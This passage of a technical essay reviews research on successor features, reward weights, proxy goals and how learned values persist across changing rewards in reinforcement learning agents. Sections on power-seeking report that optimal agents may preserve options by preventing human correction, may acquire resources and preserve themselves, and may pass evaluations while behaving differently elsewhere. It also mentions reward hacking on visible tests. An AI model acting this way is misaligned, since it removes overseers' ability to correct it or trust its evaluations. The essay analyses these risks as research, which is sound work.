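An agent that has to prepare for unknown rewards can't rely on the current one to prevent collapse. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, learn features from transitions alone. Their encoder turns each state into a feature vector, and a second network predicts the next state's vector from the current one and the action. Encoding every state as zero would make the predictions perfect. Standard precautions prevented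 this, but the vectors for different states still became more alike during training, which narrows the span. The researchers therefore added the penalty

‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²

where E averages over the states in the dataset. It is lowest when the features are equally strong and don't overlap. Even a small penalty stopped the vectors from converging. The resulting agents matched or beat ones that used more complex methods, and they still worked with datasets that covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did badly.

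In Chua and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty seemed to hinder learning. The two findings are compatible because Chua and colleagues' agents had a current reward to learn from, while Jajoo and colleagues needed a wide span to cover rewards that nobody had yet specified.

### Which features are best

Features can be diverse and still leave out what matters for choosing actions. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asks which d features give the highest average return on unknown rewards. The analysis covers rewards that are random everywhere, rewards for reaching one random goal, and rewards scattered over a few random places. The agent has ψ for a reference policy and adjusts that policy slightly towards the actions with the highest estimated values.

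The same features are best for all three kinds of reward. They are the reward patterns that, relative to their size, create the largest differences in value between actions. Ollivier measures these differences with the advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state.

In the two-room example, suppose the agent's action is its choice of the next square. A reward that is the same everywhere gives every action an advantage of zero, so a feature for it is useless, even though the successor representation amplifies it most. For rewards of equal overall size, the average squared advantage is about 3.7 when the reward differs between rooms and 0.8 when it differs between squares in one room. An agent with space for one feature should therefore record which room it is in. If γ is close to 0, however, only the next reward matters, and differences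 between nearby options become more important than large-scale ones.

Ollivier also proves that the average squared error in the value equation can't guide the choice of features, because for random rewards at every state and for random goals, it depends only on the number of independent features. Among the methods Touati and colleagues tested, forward-backward representations and a related method come closest to the optimal features, which may explain why they performed best. But Ollivier's analysis holds only for small changes to the reference policy, and it doesn't provide a way to learn the features.

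Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, provide a learning method and calculate what each omission costs. They keep an action's immediate reward exact and compress only its later effects. For a given reward, the typical error in the advantage is

γ/(1 − γ) × √(Σ σ_i²β_i²)

where the sum runs over the omitted patterns. β_i is how much of pattern i the reward contains, and σ_i is how strongly the current action affects that pattern later. Leaving a pattern out is therefore harmless if the agent can't influence it or the reward doesn't depend on it.

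### Disentangled features

In Ollivier's analysis, only the span of the features matters, so replacing two features with their sum and difference changes nothing. But if the agent learns a separate policy for each feature and combines those policies with GPI, the individual features also determine which policies it learns.

Features are disentangled if each describes something that can vary independently of the rest, such as an object's colour or its horizontal position. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) also require that the agent can control each feature without affecting the others. They divide each of k features into m ranges and train one policy for each range. GPI over these km policies can then reach at least (m + 1)^k different goals, because a goal can specify one of the m ranges for each feature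 or ignore that feature. With six features and nine ranges, 54 policies are enough for a million goals.

This works because the agent can pursue whichever part of the goal it can reach soonest, then the next, without undoing what it has already achieved. The agent is guaranteed to reach the goal, but not necessarily by the fastest route. The guarantee excludes tasks in which the order of the steps matters, such as cooking a meal.

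Grimm and colleagues compared disentangled and entangled features in a simple world where an agent can walk around and drag two objects. The disentangled features were the true horizontal and vertical positions of the agent and objects, and the entangled features were rotated mixtures of those positions. With disentangled features, the agent solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, while a deep Q-learning agent typically needed more than 400,000. Entangled features gave a much smaller initial advantage.

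The rotation preserved all the position information, but it changed both the policies the agent practised and the rewards its features could express. For example, no range of values along a diagonal axis exactly matches "the left third of the room". The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The world also meets the theorem's conditions only approximately, because dragging an object moves the agent too. Grimm and colleagues supplied the true positions, so their results support using disentangled features when they are available, but don't support the claim that an agent can find them on its own.

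### Rewards outside the span

When no weighted sum of the features equals the reward, the least-squares weights are

w = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[rφ]

where E is the average over the recorded steps. The fitted reward φ·w is the projection of r onto the span.

For example, suppose an agent has features for "red" and "ball", but the true reward is 1 for picking up something red and −1.5 for picking up something made of glass. It has records of four kinds of object, all equally common, and only the red balls are glass. The formula gives two equations:

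0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂ = 0.125

0.25w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −0.125

The solution is w = (0.5, −0.5).

| Object | Features (red, ball) | True reward | Fitted reward | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red glass ball | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Blue rubber ball | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue cube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has to pick up one of the two balls, it takes the glass one, although the reward for that is −0.5 and the reward for the rubber one is 0. The part of the reward left over after fitting the weights doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, however large it is. If that part were ten times as large, the true rewards would be 5.5, −5, 4.5 and 0, but the fitted weights would be the same, so the agent would still rate the glass ball at 0 instead of −5.

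The fit also depends on the data. If the records contained no glass balls, the weights would be (1, 0) and the agent would rate a glass ball at 1. Two agents with the same features and the same true reward can therefore pursue different objectives if their records differ.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) gives a reason to act on the projection anyway. If the agent has no information about the reward beyond the fitted weights, the best policy for the projected reward also does best on average over the possible rewards the paper considers. That policy may still do poorly when the actual reward depends heavily on the part the projection leaves out.

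### Missing features and wrong weights

Suppose a second agent does have a feature for glass, but glass was harmless under its old reward. Its weights for "red", "ball" and "glass" are (1, 0, 0), so it rates the red glass ball at 1 and picks it up. The two agents take the glass ball for different reasons, but an observer who sees only their behavior might conclude that they have the same problem.

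The second agent only needs to update its weights. Once it has seen the new rewards for all four objects, regression gives (1, 0, −1.5). Its stored ψ already covers glass, so the agent can use the new weights immediately. More examples of the same four objects don't help the first agent, because it has no weight for glass. It needs a new feature and then has to learn ψ for that feature.

Barreto and colleagues suggest monitoring the error in φ·w to detect a change of task. A sudden rise in this error could come from outdated weights or from a missing feature. Refitting the weights on varied data can distinguish the two, because it removes the error only if the weights were outdated.

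The weights can be misleading on their own. The first agent's weight of −0.5 on "ball" is the best fit available without a feature for glass, though it looks like a mistaken dislike of balls. Changing it to the true value of 0 without adding a feature for glass would make the overall fit worse.

An agent can also have adequate features and weights but inaccurate predictions. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker to stand using two versions of one successor-feature method, one that received the walker's exact state and one that received images. Both versions gave higher reward estimates to attempts that earned higher returns, which suggests that their features were adequate for the task. But the image-based version's value estimates tracked the returns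 only weakly, and it performed worse. When the researchers trained its image encoder separately, mainly to predict the next state and the action that led to it, the value estimates tracked the returns closely.

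## Which proxies survive when the weights keep changing

Suppose designers keep changing the reward weights while an agent trains a single policy, and the agent's features can express every reward the designers use. What the agent should learn depends on whether it can tell which weights are currently in use.

### Visible and hidden weights

If the agent receives w as an input, it can learn a separate behaviour for each setting of w. In the environment with decision points S and J, it can go left under (1, 0) for a return of 1.1, and go right and then up under (0, 1) for 0.9. If the two settings are equally common, it averages 1.0. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared a value network that takes the weights as an input with methods adapted from related problems. The network was the only method tested that both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt weight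 changes and reached optimal policies when the weights changed regularly.

If the weights are hidden, a policy π collects the same features whatever they are. Its average return is therefore

E[ψ^π·w] = ψ^π·E[w]

where ψ^π is what the policy collects from the start and E averages over the weights used in training. The agent can do no better than to optimise for the average weights. For an even mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). Going right and taking "middle" is then worth 0.63, going left 0.55, and going right and then up 0.45. The best policy for the mixture is best for neither reward alone, and an observer might conclude that the agent had trained on a reward for both features.

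The result doesn't depend on features. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts an older proof that, when the reward is uncertain, the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the highest expected return.

If a feature's weight is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, it averages to zero, and the best policy for an agent that can't see the weights ignores that feature. A weight that is always positive has a positive average, so its feature still matters. For example, an even mix of (1, 1) and (1, −1) averages to (1, 0), so the agent should go left. An agent that can't see the weights should therefore pursue the features that most of the training rewards have in common.

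Seeing the weights raised the average return from 0.63 to 1.0 in the first example. Seeing them can never lower the best achievable return, because the agent could always ignore them, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes this as a theorem. Even if the weights are missing from the input, an agent with memory could work them out from the rewards it has received and change its behaviour partway through.

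The pull towards the average also depends on how training scores the agent. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) study problems with a single step, such as a language model answering a prompt. Their method samples several answers, scores them all under one randomly drawn reward, and counts only the best score. This favours policies that usually produce at least one good answer for each reward. They prove that if there are m equally likely rewards, each with a different single correct answer, the best policy gives each of those answers with probability 1/m.

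The same objective applies to S and J if each route counts as one answer. Going left collects (1.1, 0), going right and then up collects (0, 0.9), and going right and taking "middle" collects 0.9 × (0.7, 0.7) = (0.63, 0.63). With two attempts and weights equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best policy goes left 43% of the time, right and then up 30%, and right and then "middle" 27%. This policy still doesn't observe the weights, but it no longer always takes the compromise route, "middle".

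### Features that always occur together

Some proxies can fail when the weights change. Under (1, 0), an agent in the S and J environment might learn to finish in one step, because going left does that and has the highest return. Under (0, 1), finishing in one step earns nothing, so training on both rewards shows that the proxy is wrong.

However, suppose two features are equal on every training step, as touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were in CoinRun. The reward is then

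r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ = φ₁(w₁ + w₂)

and only the sum of the weights affects it. A designer could train on thousands of settings and teach the agent to approach the coin when the sum is positive and avoid it when the sum is negative. None of this would reveal whether the agent was responding to the coin or to the end of the level.

Making the weights visible doesn't solve the problem, because the agent never gains anything by using more than their sum. If it later receives (10, 0) in a level where the coin is somewhere else, its behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise. An agent that stores ψ separately from w has a similar weakness, because the training targets for the two entries of ψ are identical and its network might predict both from the distance to the right-hand end.

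More generally, if some fixed combination of features, c·φ, is zero on every training step, then adding any multiple of c to w leaves all training rewards unchanged. Only new situations where c·φ is not zero can separate the features. In CoinRun, these are levels with the coin in other places.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert who optimises it, suggests how many environments this takes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its setting, observing one expert in one environment isn't enough to identify the reward. It takes at least two experts with the same reward acting under sufficiently different dynamics, and even then the reward is known only up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a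 learner that can choose the environments freely needs a number of them that grows only with log(d/ε) to recover a reward over d states to within an error of ε.

The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first also fits the best behaviour in the second, but the reverse is not true. A learner taught in the first world therefore recovers a reward that works in both, while a learner taught only in the second may recover one that fails in the first.

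These papers analyze what an ideal learner could infer, but a trained network may not infer it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy and those that do not. In two cheese-finding environments, every training method produced high returns on the levels that did not distinguish them. The researchers never used the proxy as a training reward. Yet on the other levels, policies that did badly at the true goal tended to do well at the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

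### Actions that help under most rewards

Some behaviour survives changes in the weights because it is useful under most weights. Suppose the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally likely, and the agent learns which applies after its first move from S. If it goes left, it gets 1.1, 0 or 1.1, an average of 0.73. If it goes right, it can choose the best action at J for those weights, and gets 0.72, 0.9 or 1.26, an average of 0.96. Going right is better on average, even though that step yields no features.

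Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the quantity behind this comparison, which they call average optimal value. With rewards of the form φ·w, the average optimal value of a state s is

E[max_π ψ^π(s)·w]

where E averages over a chosen distribution of weights. The maximum is inside the average because the agent can pick a different policy for each w. An agent that never learns the weights has to choose one policy for all of them, so its best return is max_π ψ^π(s)·E[w], which is never larger.

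They then define a state's power as a rescaled version that leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best achievable return from s and R(s) is the reward for being there. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

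The main theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" explain why optimal behaviour often preserves options. Suppose the futures available after action B include a copy of every future available after action A, with the states relabelled. If a reward function makes A better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes B better. So among all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it better to stay alive.

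The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. But designers don't choose rewards at random, and a short list of features may be unable to express many of the rearrangements. In the S and J environment, if nearly all the training weights are close to (1, 0), going left is usually best even though going right leaves more choices.

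*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the agent's choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. This rules out a policy that makes the same choice whatever the parameter is, but a weight-conditioned policy could qualify, with w as the parameter.

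The value of keeping options open also depends on when the agent will learn the weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) with probability 65% and (0, 1) with probability 35%. If the agent will never find out which applies, it should go left, which is worth 0.715 on average. Going right would get it at most 0.63, by taking "middle", which has that value under either reward. If the agent will find out after its first move, going right is worth 0.783 and is the better choice.

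Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work out the general case, in which a person reveals the true reward at some later time. If the probability of this happening is p on each step, the best policy until then is the one that is optimal for an ordinary reward

R′(s) = (1 − p)E[R(s)] + pE[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. When p is close to 0, the agent mainly pursues the average reward. When p is larger, it prepares for a range of possible rewards, as a driver without a passenger might wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers. Such an agent treats average optimal value as part of its objective. They warn that this can be undesirable, because an agent that shares an environment with people might protect its options by preventing them from correcting it.

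### Whether a means becomes an end

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that features useful for many rewards are likely to become goals because, all else being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks breaks many accidental correlations. But many real-world tasks require resources, so broad training could keep reinforcing resource acquisition while weakening other proxies. The paper compares this with the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it correlated with genetic fitness.

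The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. A policy might learn to acquire resources in general, with narrow exceptions for the few tasks where that doesn't help. The paper adds that a goal that helped on many training tasks will probably help on many later tasks for the same reasons, which is why its examples of learned proxies overlap with its examples of useful means.

The obvious objection is that a useful means need not become an end. An agent with accurate ψ and visible weights goes right from S because of what it can collect at J, and being at J has no weight of its own. When the weights change to (1, 0), the agent goes left because that is now better, even though it has been to J many times and received a reward there almost every time. The paper's definition allows for this objection. It counts something as a goal if the policy consistently chooses actions by predicting whether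 they will lead to it, but a note says that, on a strict reading, only goals pursued for their own sake would qualify.

This objection is strongest for agents that recalculate the value of a means whenever the reward changes, which a network trained by reinforcement learning might not do. In their paper on delayed rewards, Turner and colleagues mention the view that rewards are better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to them. On this view, training could strengthen a general tendency to go right without strengthening the calculation that originally justified going right.

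Training would push only weakly against such a tendency if the weights that penalize it are rare. Suppose an agent always goes right from S and then makes the best choice at J. It does as well as a fully flexible agent under weights (0, 1) and (1, 1), but under (1, 0) it earns 0.72 instead of 1.1. If (1, 0) applies in one episode out of 20, the average loss is only 0.019. The more widely useful a means is, the less often training can distinguish an agent that uses it as a means from one that pursues it for its own sake.

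Shah and colleagues' agent kept collecting shields when there were no monsters to guard against, but training that included stretches without monsters prevented this mistake. The experiment supports the objection if training includes enough situations where the means is useless, and the original argument if such situations are rare. It doesn't show that the agent wanted shields in any stronger sense, because a habit of collecting them would produce the same behavior.

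A wide range of reward weights is therefore a good reason to expect resource-gathering behaviour to survive. The case that resource gathering survives as a goal is weaker and depends on how the network computes its choices.

### Training in long phases

The result about average weights assumes that training mixes the rewards thoroughly. If each reward lasts a long time, the agent can relearn its policy after every change. When the weights alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in long phases, an agent that relearns quickly would average close to 1.0, while the fixed compromise earns 0.63. Long phases therefore favour agents that follow the latest reward, even if the weights are hidden.

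*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay from 2026, considers what language models learn when developers alternate between training objectives. It begins with "naive optimisers", which specialise in a single objective. A naive optimiser outperforms a compromise between the objectives while training rewards its own objective, but does badly after a switch. If developers switch quickly enough, training removes each specialist before it fully develops.

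What replaces them, according to the essay, depends on how easily the model can tell the objectives apart and on how strongly training pushes it to use the same internal machinery for all of them. This pressure increases when skills transfer between objectives or when the objectives change often. The essay predicts three patterns:

- If the objectives have a lot in common, the model becomes an "ecological generalist", with one mechanism that works for all of them.
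- If they conflict but the model can tell them apart, it learns a "conditional policy", a set of specialists and a router that selects among them.
- If they conflict and the model can't tell them apart, the result is "strategy churn", in which each phase partly overwrites what the previous one taught.

According to the essay, real systems will probably contain a mixture of these, and none of them is clearly safer than a naive optimiser. A conditional policy might behave well in every evaluation but differently elsewhere. A generalist trained on many tasks would still be under pressure to acquire resources and preserve itself.

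The essay also suggests deliberately using the pressure to share machinery. If a coding task rewards programs that only pass the visible tests, developers can ask for such programs in the prompt. Writing one is then consistent with being helpful, so training puts less pressure on the model to develop a separate policy for it. The essay offers no experiments or mathematics to support the classification.

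Commenters doubted that the categories are distinct. One argued that a conditional policy is a single structure that works everywhere, which is how the essay defines a generalist. One of the essay's writers agreed that all three could count as generalist strategies and could be nested inside one another.

The same commenter also asked why a model would ever learn a router. If training switches once from objective A to objective B, the specialist for A is always the right one in the first stage and the specialist for B in the second, so training never rewards learning to choose between them. This seems right, and it limits the prediction to training in which the objectives overlap or keep alternating. The writer had alternating objectives in mind, with developers switching back and forth between reinforcement learning and imitation of example answers. Another commenter added that slower switching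 should make churn more likely.

The categories are easier to tell apart by how behaviour changes when the reward changes. A model with a conditional policy changes its behaviour as soon as it detects the new objective, a churning model does so only after further training, and a generalist mostly keeps doing what it did before.

Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on churn and generalists in *Temporal Task Diversity*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers. Each input was a series of pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the entries of x plus some noise. The weights, t, were hidden and stayed the same throughout a series, so the network had to work them out from the earlier pairs. Here t played the same role as w does in a reward.

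At any time, the training data used M different settings of t. Earlier research with fixed settings had found that the network learns to recognise which familiar setting it is facing when M is small, but learns a general regression method that also works for new settings when M is large. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues varied M from 2 to 4,096 and also changed the settings during training, either shifting them slightly at every step or replacing them at random times. When the settings changed faster, the network learned the general method at lower values of M. With slower change, it kept specialising in the current settings for hundreds of thousands of steps.

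The specialising networks resemble strategy churn, and the others resemble generalists. But the general method estimates t from the evidence in each series and predicts accordingly, rather than assuming t is always at its average. A policy trained under changing rewards might likewise learn to infer the weights from clues in its input, in which case the result about hidden weights would not apply.

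The total number of settings a network saw in training did not explain which solution it learned. Many networks specialised even though they saw more settings in total than the number that leads to the general method when the settings are fixed. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. The network may respond to the variety of settings in its recent training, or training may favour solutions that don't need constant relearning. Faster change increases recent variety and also makes specialisation less stable, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers suggest a test that cycles repeatedly through a fixed pool of settings, which would also be closer to alternating between a few rewards. The networks here only made predictions, so applying the findings to agents that pursue rewards is an extrapolation.

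### Training for every reward a proxy might represent

Designers can also prepare for rewards they never use in training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes the designer has a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as one already in use. The true reward is unknown, but its correlation with the proxy is r on the steps the reference policy takes. The agent maximises its return under the worst true reward that fits this description.

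For a new policy π, the worst case works out as

r × E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[P]²)

P is the proxy, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and E_π[P] is its average under the new policy. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. With the true reward on the same scale, Liu and colleagues prove that the new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least this amount, as long as it never does anything the reference policy never does.

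Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four actions, A, B, C and D. The proxy is 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and r is 0.8. A policy that splits its choices evenly between A and B has an average proxy reward of 1 and a χ² of 1, so its guaranteed improvement is 0.8. A policy that always chooses A has the same average proxy reward, but its χ² is 3 and its worst case is a loss of 0.05, because the true reward might be low for A and high for B. An agent that averaged over the possible true rewards would be indifferent between these policies, while the robust agent spreads its choices across actions with the same proxy reward.

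An earlier method, ORPO, also penalises policies for departing from the reference, but it would penalise even the split between A and B. The new formula subtracts E_π[P]², which removes the penalty for the part of the change that the proxy fully explains.

In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards. It also makes the worst case easier to interpret, because its weights show which features the policy is most likely to neglect.

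The researchers tested the methods in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward measured commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The new methods had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The general version did best when the true reward could be any function with the right correlation, and the linear version did best when it had to be a weighted sum of the proxy's features. Evaluating the policies with features that the proxy had left out hardly affected the general version's results but worsened the linear version's.

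Some of the improvement came from better estimates of how the policies' visits differ. Training ORPO's estimator for longer also improved ORPO's worst-case returns. Designers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a simulation of blood glucose control.

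The guarantee doesn't distinguish between features that always occur together. On CoinRun's original training levels, the correlation between touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end is 1, so the penalty is zero and any improvement on one is an equal improvement on the other. This is correct for those levels, but when the coin moves, the agent enters states that the reference policy never visited, and the theorem no longer applies.

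## Experiments on what earlier rewards leave behind

To find out what an agent retains from an earlier reward, researchers can train it on one goal, switch it to another, and then offer it choices that neither stage of training covered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did this with agents that navigate mazes from images.

Each training maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing one object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different black or red goal. This gave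 them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each test maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added the color green and two more shapes, none of which had appeared in these agents' training, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair 100 times.

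The training rewards don't determine these choices, because a red cross is always both red and a cross, just as the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training. The old goal also appears in the second stage only when it is the new goal too, so an agent loses no reward by continuing to value it.

### Preferences after two stages

When an agent faced two objects, it could have chosen erratically or pursued whichever most resembled its latest goal. Brown and Young first checked whether its choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, so that the agent's probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. No such scores can fit circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

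They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties, although nothing in training required preferences to be this consistent. That figure is an average over about 300 agents, because it also includes agents that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

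Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared another feature.

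When the first and second goals shared a feature, that feature ended up with a higher score than if it had appeared only in the second goal, while the new feature scored much lower than usual. For example, an agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses far less, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but it made little difference when they had nothing in common.

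Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things.

An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues had the opposite result. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape. The feature an agent learns to follow seems to depend on the particular images and network, and I don't expect either result to generalise to other settings.

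### A model of how values accumulate

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has 10 numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ·u

where φ lists the object's features and u holds one learned weight for each feature. These weights play the same part in the agent's choices as w plays in the reward, but the two can differ.

The higher v is, the more likely the agent is to reach the object instead of reaching nothing. Training raises v to a target, t, and then stops, because the model includes a small bonus for randomness that eventually outweighs the benefit of greater reliability. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal to completion changes the weights to

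u + (t − φ·u)/(φ·φ) × φ

The first bracket is the goal's target value minus its present value. Every goal has two features, so φ·φ is 2 and training adds half of this difference to each feature's weight, leaving the other weights unchanged. The settings of u that give a goal its target value form a flat surface called a hyperplane. Training projects u onto this hyperplane, which means it moves u to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training projects the result of the first onto another hyperplane.

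Suppose the target is 1 and all the weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the goal then changes to a black cross, the agent already values it at 0.5 because of its shape. The shortfall is 0.5, so black and cross gain 0.25 each.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
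| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

After the second stage, red keeps its full weight, the shared shape has gained weight, and black has half the weight it would have had without the first stage. The agent that trained on the red cross and then the black one now values its current goal at 1 and its old goal at 1.25, so it would slightly prefer the old goal if given a choice.

If the second goal were a black ring instead, all four features would end up at 0.5 whichever goal came first. This matches the finding that order matters little for goals that share no features.

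Brown and Young note that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. In an effect called blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food does not surprise it. The agents' training curves fit the same explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but some agents had no drop, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued.

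The full model lets features gain weight at different rates and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Starting from zero with the fitted parameters, it assigns about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape and about 56% of a red diamond's value to its colour. The model can therefore reproduce the difference between those two agents.

### What endless cycling would do in this model

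Brown and Young stopped at two stages, but the same equations can be run for longer. Suppose training cycles forever among n goals that share a shape and differ in colour. The result below follows from the equal-salience model, but the paper does not report it.

Starting from zero, every update changes the shape's weight and one colour's weight by the same amount. The shape's weight therefore always equals the sum of the colours' weights. Repeated projection converges to a point that lies on all n hyperplanes, where every goal has its target value of 1. If the shape's weight at that point is s, each colour's weight must be 1 − s. This gives

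s = n(1 − s)

so the shape's weight is n/(n + 1) and each colour's is 1/(n + 1).

When the training goals are a red cross and a black cross, the weight on "cross" goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.6875, and settles at 2/3. Each colour settles at 1/3. With nine colours, "cross" would have a weight of 0.9 and each colour 0.1. The agent would then value a cross in a colour it had never seen almost as much as one of its training goals.

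Making the shape harder to learn slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If there are n colours and the shape gains k times as much as a colour from each update, the shape's weight tends to nk/(nk + 1). For k = 0.2, this limit is 0.29 with two colours and 0.8 with 20.

The result supports the earlier argument that agents keep the features their rewards share, but it doesn't depend on hidden reward weights, since the agent here can see its goal. The shape gains weight because it appears in every goal.

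After a single pass through the goals, the colours get 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, in order of appearance, so the first one keeps the most. Cycling through the goals evens this out. All of this assumes that a weight never changes while its feature is absent. A real network that spends a long time on other goals may well forget old ones, and two stages of training give only limited evidence about how quickly.

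### How well the model fits, and where it might not hold

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones by measuring how far the predicted choice probabilities were from the observed ones. In the harder test, they fitted the models to one-stage agents only and then used them to predict the behaviour of two-stage agents.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents in the harder test |
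|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Latest goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Both goals, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The poor result for "latest goal only" is good evidence that the first stage matters. The evidence that order matters is weaker, since a model that leaves it out does almost as well on the full data. One reason may be that order rarely makes much difference. In the simple version, it matters only when the two goals share exactly one feature, which was true for 40 of the 96 two-stage agents. Even then the difference is modest. Learning the red and black crosses in sequence gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, while learning them together or cycling between them endlessly gives 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The model that includes order has a clearer advantage in the harder test.

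The researchers also fitted separate weights to each agent's choices to find the lowest error that any weighted sum of features could reach, which was 0.125. Giving each agent a separate score for every object reduced the error to 0.092. So a weighted sum captures most, but not all, of the structure in these preferences.

That may be partly because Brown and Young built their objects from separable features, colour and shape, and few real goals divide so neatly. They also used one network architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The overall patterns average over dozens of agents with different combinations of colour and shape, which partly makes up for the single seed, but an individual example could be a fluke.

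More importantly, keeping an old value never reduced the agent's reward in the main two-stage experiments. An agent that still valued blue diamonds encountered none while it learned to reach red crosses. These experiments therefore show that old values can survive when later training doesn't oppose them. Experiments in which the proxy sometimes fails are more useful for finding out how much opposition it takes to remove it.

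### How often a proxy has to fail

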